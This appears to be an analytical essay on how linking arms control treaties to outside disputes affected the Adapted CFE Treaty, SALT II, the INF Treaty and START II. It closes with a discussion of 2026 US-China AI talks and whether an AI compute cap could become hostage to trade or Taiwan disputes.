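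Graef sees a deeper cause than the linkage. The arms control agreements of the 1990s confirmed the military balance of that decade, and governments expected to adjust them gradually as they built a European order that Russia could also accept. But Russia and the West never agreed on Russia's place in that order, so the agreements lost their purpose and nobody could reform them. The best evidence for this is that the talks among 36 states in 2010 and 2011 failed even though the negotiators had set aside the linkage between ratification and Russian withdrawal.

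Wilcox explains Russia's conduct by what the treaty did for Russia and what it cost, and compares the circumstances of three Russian decisions:

| | 1999 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's decision | Signed the Adapted Treaty | Ratified it | Suspended the original treaty |
| NATO | Three former Warsaw Pact states joined; NATO bombed Yugoslavia | Seven more states joined, including the Baltic three | Georgia and Ukraine were possible members |
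| Russia's neighbours | Russia promised cuts in Georgia and Moldova | Some withdrawals had taken place | Tension with Georgia was rising; the withdrawal from Moldova had stalled |
| Russia at home | Weak economy and army | Stronger central government | Oil income, foreign debt repaid, more assertive army |

In 1999 Russia was weak and hoped the Adapted Treaty would soften the effects of NATO's enlargement. By 2007 NATO had enlarged again, and the United States planned to put missile defences, which no CFE cap covered, in Poland and the Czech Republic. The treaty now did less for Russia, and its flank limits and inspections had become more of a nuisance because Russia could afford to rebuild its army. Wilcox counts NATO's refusal to ratify among Russia's main complaints, but concludes that Russia finally abandoned the treaty because it wanted to dominate its neighbours, increasingly by military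 means.

### If NATO had ratified in 2002

The linkage was certainly enough to keep the Adapted Treaty out of force, since any one NATO member could block it alone by not ratifying. It is much less certain that the treaty would have entered into force without the linkage.

The allies had their best opportunity to ratify the treaty in the second half of 2002. Russia's record of keeping its promises was strongest then, and relations were good enough that NATO and Russia had set up a joint council in May.

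Dunay, who wanted the allies to ratify first, contrasted this "dynamic" approach with their "static" insistence on full and verified compliance. He favored ratifying first mainly because conventional arms control no longer had much strategic importance in Europe, so the allies risked little by doing so. Dunay also suspected that "one state", evidently the United States, had a hidden agenda of containing Russia in the former Soviet republics. He gave no direct evidence for this, and the United States' 2007 offer to ratify in steps counts against it, at least for the later years.

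If the allies had taken his advice at the Prague summit in November 2002, President Bush would have needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify the treaty. Kühn thinks submitting it in 2000 would have been a "forlorn hope", because Russia's promises to withdraw were only politically binding. The prospects were somewhat better by late 2002, since Senator Helms was about to retire and the White House was on friendly terms with Moscow. But Joe Biden, who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had asked in 1997 whether the Clinton administration had sold out the Caucasus. Richard Lugar, who succeeded him in January 2003, had once described Americans and Russians as "tough-minded rivals". All hundred senators had voted for the 1997 conditions. The Bush administration had also tied ratification to the Istanbul commitments in 2001, so it would have had to argue against its own position.

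The Senate might well have approved the treaty, but probably with new conditions about Russian troops. If those conditions had barred the president from depositing the instrument of ratification until the troops left, the linkage would have remained in American law after NATO had dropped it.

Other allies could also have delayed ratification. In December 2002 the Duma accused both Turkey and the United States of artificially holding it up. Romania, which borders Moldova and joined NATO in 2004, was still defending the linkage in 2006. Even if every NATO member had ratified, along with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and the three signatories about to join the alliance, the treaty would have had only 26 of the 30 ratifications it needed.

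The remaining four were Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova. There is no reason to think Georgia was bluffing when it threatened in 2001 not to ratify. Moldova is harder to judge, because its government was friendly to Moscow until November 2003 and Dunay mentions signs that it might let Russia keep a legal base there. It might have ratified as part of a settlement, but without one it had little reason to give up its veto. Azerbaijan had complained about unaccounted-for treaty-limited weapons in its conflict with Armenia. Dunay did not think the treaty's entry into force depended on that complaint, but under the thirty-state rule Azerbaijan could have blocked the treaty over it.

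Dunay saw this danger in his own proposal. If everyone else ratified, Georgia and Moldova would face growing pressure to do the same, and Russia less pressure to keep its promises. He thought this would be "unfortunate", given how much stronger Russia was than either of them. Russia had already used visas and gas supplies against Georgia. Once 26 or 28 states had ratified, it could also have told European governments that two small countries were holding up arms control for the whole continent.

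Georgia and Moldova would then have had to either hold out and take the blame for the treaty's failure, or give in. Giving in would have gained them a stronger legal rule on host-state consent, but lost them their best means of getting Russia to observe it. Moldova would have gained particularly little, since the rule covered only heavy weapons and Russia had already removed those.

The willing states might have broken the deadlock by applying the treaty provisionally. That would have isolated Georgia and Moldova further, but it would at least have shown whether Russia valued the new caps enough to cooperate on withdrawing its troops from both countries.

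Even if NATO had begun ratifying in 2002, the Adapted Treaty would probably not have entered into force by 2007, mainly because of Georgia. Georgia might have ratified in 2006 or 2007, when Russia was leaving Batumi and Akhalkalaki, but only if the two countries had also settled their dispute over Gudauta. NATO's members would still have gained something by ratifying early, because Russia could no longer have accused them of finding pretexts.

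### Caps that limited almost nobody

NATO could easily wait because the new limits would hardly have affected it. The United States was an extreme case, with 90 tanks in Europe in January 2009 out of 4,006 allowed. Even the Adapted Treaty's lower ceiling for American tanks was twenty times that number. But its allies were also well below their limits. According to Witkowsky and colleagues, NATO's members in the treaty together held 48 per cent of their permitted tanks, 60 per cent of their permitted artillery and armoured combat vehicles, and just under half of their permitted attack helicopters and combat aircraft.

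The caps remained far above the forces countries actually had. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2023), Germany could keep more than 4,000 tanks but had fewer than 350. The United States could station 784 combat aircraft in Europe, while its air force command for Europe and Africa had 217 aircraft of all kinds. The institute calls the caps "largely irrelevant" and considers data exchanges and inspections the most valuable part of the treaty.

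Until December 2007 NATO had these benefits under the original treaty, and the adapted treaty's improvements were useful but not urgent. No allied government had to buy a weapon, keep a base open or change a war plan because the adapted treaty was delayed.

The same figures support Dunay's case for ratifying first, because caps so far above NATO's forces would hardly have constrained it. The drawbacks of ratifying were political, because the allies would have given up a means of pressing Russia to withdraw from Georgia and Moldova, and both countries would have felt abandoned.

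Russia lost more from the delay, though its losses also lay mostly in the future. Moscow wanted limits on forces in the Baltic states for political reasons, although Dunay considered them militarily unnecessary because Russia was far stronger than any of the three. Shortly before the Prague summit, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, reportedly said that Moscow's only real objection to the Baltic states joining NATO was that they were outside the treaty. Russia also had to do without the territorial ceilings. Few allied tanks were in Poland or Romania at the time, but the ceilings would have protected Russia if NATO later decided to station more forces there.

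A cap well above current forces begins to matter when a country rearms. The Foreign Policy Research Institute noted in 2023 that European rearmament might eventually conflict with the old ceilings. Poland, whose tank limit was 1,730, was buying more than 1,200 combat vehicles and other equipment from the United States and South Korea.

Russia therefore wanted ratification more than NATO did, which gave the linkage some force. But Russia mainly wanted protection against a future build-up, and NATO was asking it to give up positions in Moldova and Georgia that it was already using. NATO was under little pressure to improve the offer. Neither side suffered enough from the delay to make a large concession, and both could leave the dispute unresolved for years.

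### Why Russia stopped implementing the original treaty

The main difficulty with blaming the linkage alone for Russia's suspension of the treaty is that by 2007 ratification by itself would probably not have satisfied Russia. Ratification was only one of Russia's six demands that June. Another was the abolition of the flank limits, so Russia was asking NATO's members to ratify a treaty it already wanted to change. Russia also objected to missile defences, which the treaty did not cover.

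The growth of Russia's demands partly supports Kühn's explanation. In 2002 Russian officials mostly asked for ratification and for the Baltic states to join the treaty. They asked for more during the delay, as NATO took in new members and the United States planned bases in Bulgaria and Romania. Earlier ratification might have met Russia's demands while they were still modest, although Georgia could have kept the caps from taking effect even then.

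Dunay did not expect Russia to leave. He thought leaving would help Russia only if it rearmed on a large scale, which he considered highly unlikely because of the expense and the political damage. He predicted that Russia would express its dissatisfaction in strong words but not take "decisive action". He was wrong, and Wilcox's comparison suggests this was because oil revenue had made rearmament affordable by 2007 and Putin cared less about Western disapproval.

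The suspension also suited the Russian army. Wilcox notes that NATO's members kept to their limits while Russian commanders no longer had to keep to theirs in the south. Eight months after the suspension, Russia was at war with Georgia. Wilcox quotes the Russian military journalist Alexander Golts, who wrote in 2015 that leaving the treaty had allowed Russia to concentrate troops in secret for its operations in Ukraine. That year Russia also planned bases near the Ukrainian border, one of them for more than 1,300 armoured vehicles. Inspectors could have visited these bases under the CFE rules.

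Some of this evidence depends on hindsight. Golts was writing after the annexation of Crimea, and Putin may not have had such operations in mind in 2007. Russia also gave up useful inspection rights when it suspended the treaty. In 1999 its inspectors had visited the Aviano air base in Italy while NATO was using it to bomb Yugoslavia. More than a year after the suspension, Russia was still offering to return on its own terms, which suggests that it had not yet decided to abandon the treaty for good.

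Graef's explanation works better for the years after the 2008 war than for the 2007 suspension. Russia and NATO already disagreed deeply about European security in 1999, when NATO went to war with Yugoslavia over Moscow's objections and admitted three of Moscow's former allies, but they still signed the Adapted Treaty that November. Something else must have changed by 2007, most likely Russia's strength. In 1999 Russia had been too weak to turn down a bargain it partly disliked. After the 2008 war, however, the dispute over Georgia's borders made it almost impossible to write a rule on host-state consent that both sides could sign, whatever NATO decided about ratification.

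Russia's broken Istanbul promises were a good reason for allied parliaments not to vote on the Adapted Treaty, but they do not explain why Russia stopped sending data under the original treaty, which NATO was still carrying out.

The linkage helped bring down the original treaty, but probably not by itself. It left Russia bound to a treaty that everyone agreed was out of date, and gave Putin a partly fair complaint to make to European governments. If the Adapted Treaty had been in force by 2008, Russia would have had less to complain about. But sending tanks into Georgia that August would have breached one of the new treaty's central rules, which required a party's consent before foreign forces entered its territory, and the treaty might well have broken down then.

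Responsible Statecraft's *How the best hope for avoiding a Russia crisis vanished* is much harsher on NATO. Published in February 2022, as Russian forces gathered around Ukraine, it argues that the CFE Treaty might have averted the crisis. It blames NATO's members for stalling on ratification and calls the loss of the treaty "a blunder".

The article is right that Russia faced no CFE limits or inspections when it assembled those forces. But it weakens its case by claiming that Russia had either withdrawn the deployments NATO objected to or had OSCE authorisation for them, since neither was true of Russia's presence at Gudauta. The article also says that Washington and its allies refused to consider ratification in 2007, but the United States presented a plan for it that October.

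It is also unclear whether the caps would have prevented the build-up. The Adapted Treaty would have allowed Russia 6,350 tanks west of the Urals and, outside the flank zone, left it largely free to choose where to put them. Inspections would have made the preparations harder to conceal, but these were publicly visible by February 2022. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that the treaty could limit deception and give warning but was never meant to make aggression impossible. In 2025, Simonet also saw the treaty's definitions, weapons categories and verification procedures as possible models for a ceasefire in Ukraine.

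### Whether the linkage moved any troops

Russia withdrew a great deal while NATO was withholding ratification. It gave up three bases in Georgia, took its heavy weapons out of Moldova and sent 58 trainloads of equipment and ammunition out of Transnistria, according to Witkowsky and colleagues. Some of this would surely have happened anyway. Most of the garrison in Moldova had already left by 1999, before NATO set any conditions for ratification.

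The treaty had its clearest effect on Russian policy just before the leaders signed it. According to Kühn, the foreign ministers of Russia, Georgia and Moldova finally agreed on schedules at a late-night meeting on the eve of the Istanbul summit. Wilcox thinks the states would probably not have signed the Adapted Treaty there without these promises. Russia wanted it signed because of NATO's enlargement, and could get the signatures the next morning by making the promises.

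The prospect of ratification may also have had some influence in 2000 and 2001. Dunay notes that Russia gave priority in Moldova to its obligations under the CFE regime, as one would expect from a government that wanted the treaty ratified. But Russia may simply have wanted to avoid public criticism.

The evidence for any such influence after 2002 is weak. Kühn suggests that NATO's policy backfired, because Russia began to slow the removal of ammunition from Moldova "as early as 2003". But train records show that more trains left in 2003 than in all the other years combined. Even so, visa bans and an offer of debt relief explain the 2003 removals better than the linkage does, and the exposed position of the Russian bases better explains the later withdrawals from Georgia.

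By the time Socor defended the incentive in June 2006, it was no longer producing withdrawals from Moldova. The German arms control scholar Wolfgang Zellner concluded in 2009, in an article Wilcox cites, that NATO had failed in its attempt to use the treaty to make Russia settle its disputes with Georgia and Moldova. His conclusion is fair about the disputes, but it gives the treaty too little credit for Russia's 1999 promises and perhaps for the withdrawals of the next two years.

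Wilcox adds that Russia became more willing to abandon its remaining promises once it saw that NATO would keep enlarging regardless of the treaty. The reward for keeping them had also become more distant. In 1999 Russia could exchange a promise for thirty signatures within days. After 2002 it would have had to withdraw its troops first and then wait, perhaps for years, for thirty countries to ratify the treaty, with no assurance that all of them would.

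## Three nuclear treaties tied to outside disputes

The Adapted Treaty failed for several reasons, so its history alone cannot show what linkage usually does. Washington and Moscow had linked nuclear treaties to other disputes before 1999, and Russia did so again in 2000, while the Adapted Treaty awaited ratification. Three of these treaties, SALT II, the INF Treaty and START II, have well-documented histories. In each case, one side held back the agreement because of something the treaty did not cover.

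### SALT II: a brigade in Cuba and a war in Afghanistan

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers at first, and 2,250 from January 1981. The Soviet Union would have had to give up about 270, while the United States was below the limit and could have added some. Lower limits applied to launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. The treaty would have run until the end of 1985.

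The Senate was still holding hearings when American intelligence identified a Soviet combat brigade of 2,000 to 3,000 men in Cuba. Frank Church, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, announced the discovery on 30 August. Time's *The Storm over Cuba* quotes him as seeing "no likelihood" of ratification while the troops remained. Henry Jackson, a Democrat who opposed the treaty, thought it had no chance unless the Soviets withdrew them.

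Like the senators' demand over Cuba, NATO's later demand over Moldova would have made Moscow withdraw a small force from a third country before new limits on weapons took effect. But the senators had a much weaker case, because the Soviet Union had never promised to remove its troops from Cuba, Cuba's government wanted them there, and their presence broke no treaty. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had little to bargain with except Moscow's wish for SALT II. The Soviets refused to withdraw the brigade and said it was training Cuban soldiers. The Carter administration eventually concluded that the brigade had been in Cuba for 17 years.

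In October Church reduced his demand. NZPA-Reuter's *Troops row still a threat to S.A.L.T* reported that he would propose a reservation allowing the treaty to take effect only after the president certified that the Soviet troops in Cuba would not take part in combat. Carter might have been able to certify this even if all the troops stayed.

The Cuban dispute delayed the Senate's debate, and the majority leader, Robert Byrd, was still trying to schedule it when Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked Byrd to postpone it. He still considered ratification in America's interest, but the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time", according to the American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980). In *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, he promised to keep ratification "under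 active review" as circumstances changed.

Carter's request was more of a protest than an offer to bargain. He did not tell Moscow what it would have to do to get the vote back. A withdrawal from Afghanistan might have been enough, and the Soviet government could have ordered one, but it was very unlikely to abandon a war for a treaty with six years left to run. Its last troops did not leave until 1989.

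It is also unclear how much either dispute changed the outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*, a 1987 opinion article, attributes the treaty's defeat to the Cuban affair. Time had reported that before the brigade became public, several undecided senators seemed ready to vote for the treaty if defence spending rose. In a 1986 statement held by the Reagan Library, President Ronald Reagan described SALT II as "clearly headed for defeat" before Carter's request, but he was justifying his own decision to abandon its limits. On the day of Carter's request, Washington insiders already disagreed about whether the treaty had been moribund before the invasion, according to a news report now in the CIA FOIA Reading Room.

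### Limits without ratification

Although the Senate never voted on SALT II, both governments broadly kept to its limits for more than six years. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a short history of the agreement, describes how. In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut the limits if Moscow showed equal restraint. He renewed the policy in 1985, when he dismantled a missile submarine to give the Soviets more time to show that restraint.

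In 1979 the Soviet Union had about 750 launchers for ballistic missiles with multiple warheads. By 1986 it was within a few launchers of the 1,200 that SALT II allowed, and the number of warheads on its ballistic missiles had grown from about 7,000 to over 9,000. Reagan cited these figures to show, correctly, that the treaty permitted a large build-up. They also show that Moscow was staying within the launcher limits even though it had no treaty obligation to do so.

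Reagan accused the Soviets of breaking other rules. They were deploying the SS-25, which he counted as a second new type of intercontinental missile when SALT II allowed only one, and they were encrypting data from their missile tests. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, without listing Afghanistan among his reasons. He later explained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that Soviet violations were the main reason.

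On 28 November 1986, the United States' 131st B-52 bomber equipped for cruise missiles landed at a Texas air base. Its arrival put the country over SALT II's combined limit of 1,320 multiple-warhead missile launchers and cruise-missile bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called the step a "major mistake". The treaty would have expired eleven months earlier even if the Senate had approved it.

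Carter's postponement therefore left the two countries without a binding treaty, but they kept many of its practical benefits. This was easier with nuclear launchers than it would have been with the Adapted Treaty's tanks, because each government could count the other's launchers by satellite without permission. The parties to the CFE Treaty relied on inspections and detailed reports, and Russia could stop both, as it did in 2007.

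### The INF Treaty: a condition that Gorbachev dropped

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty dealt mainly with missiles that could reach targets across Europe but not across the Atlantic. Reagan and Gorbachev settled much of it in Reykjavik in October 1986. Each side would remove all its medium-range missiles from Europe within five years and could keep 100 warheads, the Soviets in Asia and the Americans on their own territory.

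But Gorbachev would accept this only as part of a package that also covered long-range missiles and limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on shooting down incoming missiles. Gorbachev wanted to confine that research to laboratories. In a February 1987 directive, Reagan described the package as an attempt at "killing" SDI and a step backwards from the 1985 Geneva summit, where the two leaders had agreed to seek a separate INF agreement.

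Reagan could have met much of this condition himself, since SDI was his own government's programme. He refused because he valued SDI more than the agreement. In his May 1986 statement, he had called it "our best hope" for a future that relied more on defence.

Soviet leaders gradually came to doubt the package. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), American representatives told Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, that the package made further progress impossible and that the two sides should negotiate each issue separately. In a Politburo discussion, also published by the Archive, former foreign minister Andrei Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20, the main Soviet medium-range missile, out of the package. He acknowledged that this would be "a step backwards" but thought it could lead to a partial agreement.

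Gorbachev took medium-range missiles in Europe out of the negotiating package on 28 February 1987. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* reproduces the paper that the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov gave the Americans there, which proposed a separate agreement on these missiles "without delay". The Soviets said they had heard "more than once" that this step would make an agreement easy, and invited the Americans to prove it. They also offered to withdraw other missiles from East Germany and Czechoslovakia once the two sides had signed.

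Three days later Reagan welcomed the removal of "a serious obstacle", according to the Reagan Library (1987). He and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December, a little over nine months after the Soviet announcement. It went beyond the Reykjavik terms and banned both countries' ground-launched missiles of this class worldwide. Savranskaya and Blanton note in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet military had to give up some of its most advanced systems, especially the Oka missile.

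The linkage produced no limits on SDI, but it may have helped the two leaders agree on medium-range missiles, since they had worked out the main terms while negotiating all the issues together. Gorbachev then kept those terms and dropped the SDI condition.

Gorbachev kept the condition for long-range missiles, where he had a stronger argument for it. A country that expects its rival to build missile defences has good reason not to reduce the missiles that would have to get through them. In the February paper the Soviets called this an "organic interrelationship". The condition was harder to justify for medium-range missiles in Europe, which had much less to do with a programme for defending the United States, so he dropped it for those.

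The rest of the linkage probably slowed the talks on long-range missiles. In February 1987 Vorontsov told the American adviser Paul Nitze that the two sides were not far apart on these weapons and the trouble was Washington's refusal to deal with limits in space. After the December summit, Secretary of State George Shultz still saw no sign that Moscow had dropped the linkage, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan, Shultz Debate Summit Results* (1987). The two countries did not sign START I, the treaty on long-range weapons, until 31 July 1991.

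Gorbachev could drop the condition with the agreement of a few colleagues and announce the change on television. It would have been harder for NATO to drop its own condition, because its members had adopted it jointly and the US Senate had an interest in keeping it.

### START II: a condition written into law

The United States and Russia signed START II in January 1993. It would have reduced each side's deployed long-range warheads to no more than 3,500 and banned land-based intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate gave its consent in January 1996. Russia's parliament delayed much longer, partly because of the cost. As Boese explains in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (2002), Russia relied more than the United States on the missiles the treaty would ban, and would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles to keep up.

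The Russians also worried about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. In September 1997 the United States and Russia signed a package of agreements in New York. One gave both sides until the end of 2007 to carry out the START II reductions. Others, which three other former Soviet republics also signed, settled which states had succeeded the Soviet Union as parties to the ABM Treaty and which defences against shorter-range missiles it allowed.

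Each side then waited for the other. The Clinton administration would not send the New York agreements to the Senate until Russia had ratified START II, according to the Arms Control Association's *Helms Sets June Deadline for ABM Agreements*. The Duma postponed its vote several times, including after the American air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 and on Yugoslavia in March 1999. Those two postponements resembled Carter's in 1980, because the deputies were protesting against a war and had set no condition that Washington could meet.

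Clinton could not put the ABM agreements into effect without the Senate's consent. The condition that Kerry had called "hostage-taking" in the 1997 debate on the Flank Document required the president to submit the agreement on successor states to the Senate. That gave senators who disliked the ABM Treaty a chance to vote against it.

The Duma finally approved START II on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000). Under Article 9 of the ratification law, translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, Russia would exchange its instrument of ratification, and so bring START II into force, only after the United States had ratified the New York agreements. Article 2 gave Russia the right to withdraw from START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty. It also listed other grounds, including threatening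 military decisions by NATO, much as the Duma did in its 2004 statement on the Adapted Treaty.

Article 9 was far clearer than NATO's wording on Moldova and Georgia, because it named each document the United States had to ratify. But Clinton could not meet the condition alone. He needed two-thirds of the Senate, and on 26 April Jesse Helms declared that any modified ABM Treaty the administration negotiated would be "dead on arrival" in his committee. In the same speech, *Negotiations with Russia on a Revised U.S.-Soviet ABM Treaty* (2000), Helms accused Clinton of withholding the New York agreements for fear that the Senate would reject them and so clear the way for missile defences. Helms opposed Clinton, so this may not be a fair account of Clinton's motives, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* confirms that Clinton never submitted the agreements.

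Clinton's successor, George W. Bush, wanted missile defences and saw no value in the agreements. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day the Russian foreign ministry announced that START II had no prospect of taking effect and that Russia no longer considered itself obliged to refrain from actions that would defeat the treaty's purpose. In the statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), the ministry claimed that the Americans had understood they had to ratify the package as Russia had. An American official told Boese that Russia's linkages had "made it impossible for START II to enter into force".

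Both accounts are partly right. The United States did not meet Russia's condition, but Russia had chosen one that depended on a hostile Senate. Boese writes that many Russian politicians disliked START II and came to see it as leverage for saving the ABM Treaty. It gave them little leverage over Bush, who did not much want START II. His State Department spokesman said the president was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads.

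The loss of START II affected the kinds of missile the two countries could keep more than the number of warheads. In May 2002 Bush and Putin signed a new treaty that committed each side to fewer than 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012, well below the START II limit. Unlike START II, it did not ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles, so Russia could extend the life of old multiple-warhead missiles such as the SS-18. Bush's father had called such missiles "the most destabilizing strategic weapons".

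### What the statistics measure

In all three cases, the linking side failed to get what it wanted, but statistical research on other negotiations finds that linkage can help states reach agreement. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work*, defines issue linkage as negotiating several issues at the same time to settle them together. He tested its effect on negotiations over European military alliances from 1860 to 1945.

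Most records of diplomacy make this hard to test because they list the treaties that states signed. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XII-7*, a discussion of Poast's later book on alliance talks, points out the less well-known fact that many negotiations failed. If a researcher looks only at successes, linkage may appear in many of them without having caused any. Poast therefore collected data on failed negotiations and combined them with an existing database of alliances. He then used matching, which compares cases with linkage to otherwise similar cases without it.

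In these data, linkage meant offering trade cooperation alongside the military alliance. Such offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945, but had no positive effect between 1815 and 1859. Matching also cannot rule out every hidden difference between negotiations with and without trade offers. Governments may have offered trade mainly when they already badly wanted an alliance or thought an agreement was close.

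Researchers later tested whether linkage also makes states more likely to keep an agreement. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility*, examined the alliances of buffer states, which lie between two rivals. These alliances are a hard test because buffer states are prone to invasion and so have trouble keeping their allies committed. Trade provisions made these alliances more credible too. Linkage also helped in U.S. trade talks with Japan and Europe between 1970 and 1999, when tying farm goods to industrial goods within a formal institution encouraged both to open their farm markets.

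These findings offer little support for NATO's policy after 2002. A state that offers trade along with an alliance gives the other government an extra reason to sign, and both sides settle everything at once. NATO instead made ratification of a treaty Russia had already signed conditional on Russia meeting its Istanbul commitments, which Russia was reluctant to do. If Russia refused, neither side got the new caps. The alliance data do not measure how often this kind of linkage succeeds.

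Linkage is most likely to help when the added issue makes the whole agreement more attractive to the hesitating government. Settling the issues together is not enough by itself. Gorbachev's package at Reykjavik fits Poast's definition well, but the added issue was a loss for Reagan.

In Istanbul, Russia made promises in exchange for signatures on the Adapted Treaty. That exchange was this kind of linkage, and the 2007 parallel actions package was an attempt to return to it.

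### The four treaties compared

Russia did more of what NATO asked, though partly for other reasons, than the country under pressure did in any of the nuclear cases. The Soviet brigade stayed in Cuba, Reagan kept SDI, and the Senate never voted on the New York agreements. Four well-known disputes between Moscow and Washington or its allies cannot show how often linkage works, especially because conditions that are met quickly attract less attention than those that hold up a treaty for years.

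The weapons limits fared best when governments stopped making them depend on settling the other dispute. Gorbachev dropped his condition for a deal on medium-range missiles, and Carter and Brezhnev promised to observe limits that the Senate had not approved.

| | SALT II | INF Treaty | START II | Adapted Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the condition | Senators, then President Carter | Gorbachev | Russia's parliament | President Clinton, then NATO's members |
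| What it concerned | Soviet troops in Cuba, then the invasion of Afghanistan | American missile defence research | US ratification of the 1997 New York agreements | Flank limits, then Russian forces in Moldova and Georgia |
| Could the other side meet it? | Yes, but Carter named no specific step | Yes, but Reagan valued SDI more | Only with two-thirds of the Senate | Largely, though separatists could obstruct it |
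| What became of it | Moscow did not withdraw | Gorbachev dropped it in February 1987 | The United States never met it | Russia met it in part |
| What became of the limits | Never law; both sides broadly observed them until 1986 | In force from 1988 to 2019 | Never law; a 2002 treaty set lower warhead limits without the ban on multiple warheads | Never law; Russia stopped observing the original treaty in 2007 |

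## Tying an agreement on AI to other disputes

The United States and China have started talking about the risks of AI but have not agreed on any limits. They also disagree over Taiwan, tariffs, rare earths and computer chips, and either government could refuse to limit AI until the other gave way on one of these. The closest equivalent to the CFE Treaty's limits on tanks would be a compute cap, an agreed limit on the computing power used to train or run AI systems.

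### The talks of 2026

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. In the seventh item, the two countries agree to establish an AI Dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same steps but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but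 that analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This rule covers how armies use AI and would not limit anyone's computing power. A binding cap on computing power still looks distant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on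 safety.

Neither government has publicly made the AI talks depend on anything else. Xinhua's list has the AI Dialogue and the trade agreements as separate items, neither conditional on the other, and does not include Taiwan or chip exports. But official lists are weak evidence about private bargaining. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* notes that the American summary of an earlier summit, in Beijing in May 2026, omitted Taiwan, which was reportedly a prominent subject in the leaders' private talks. Trump acknowledged afterwards that they had talked about Taiwan a lot, and he described a pending arms sale to the island as a negotiating chip.

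Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding on military AI. The timing gives this some support. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Xi still met Trump three days later and, by Bessent's account, agreed to the rule. But neither side gave up much by agreeing to the rule, so this does not show that a compute cap would survive a similar dispute.

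### Ties that exist and ties that people fear

China has already stopped one set of security talks over an outside dispute. In July 2024 its foreign ministry announced the suspension of consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. The two countries had held a round of these talks the previous November. China asked the United States to respect its core interests, but did not specify which sales would have to stop, or for how long, before the talks could resume. President Carter likewise did not specify what would have to change when he postponed SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan.

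China applied the linkage selectively. In November 2024, four months after China halted regular arms control talks over the arms sales, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The trade deal of autumn 2025 was also a real linkage, but a more constructive one. China agreed to effectively eliminate its current and proposed export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States delayed an export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until 10 November 2026, as Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports. Each government gave up a restriction that hurt the other, so adding issues made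 the deal more attractive to both. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders later extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

That exchange covered tariffs and export controls, and no published text extends it to the AI Dialogue. But the same officials handle trade and AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September AI talks within consultations on economic and trade issues, and Bessent, who worked on the incident channel, also speaks for the administration on trade. If the trade talks broke down, the AI Dialogue could lose its meetings even if neither government meant to link them, though this has not happened so far.

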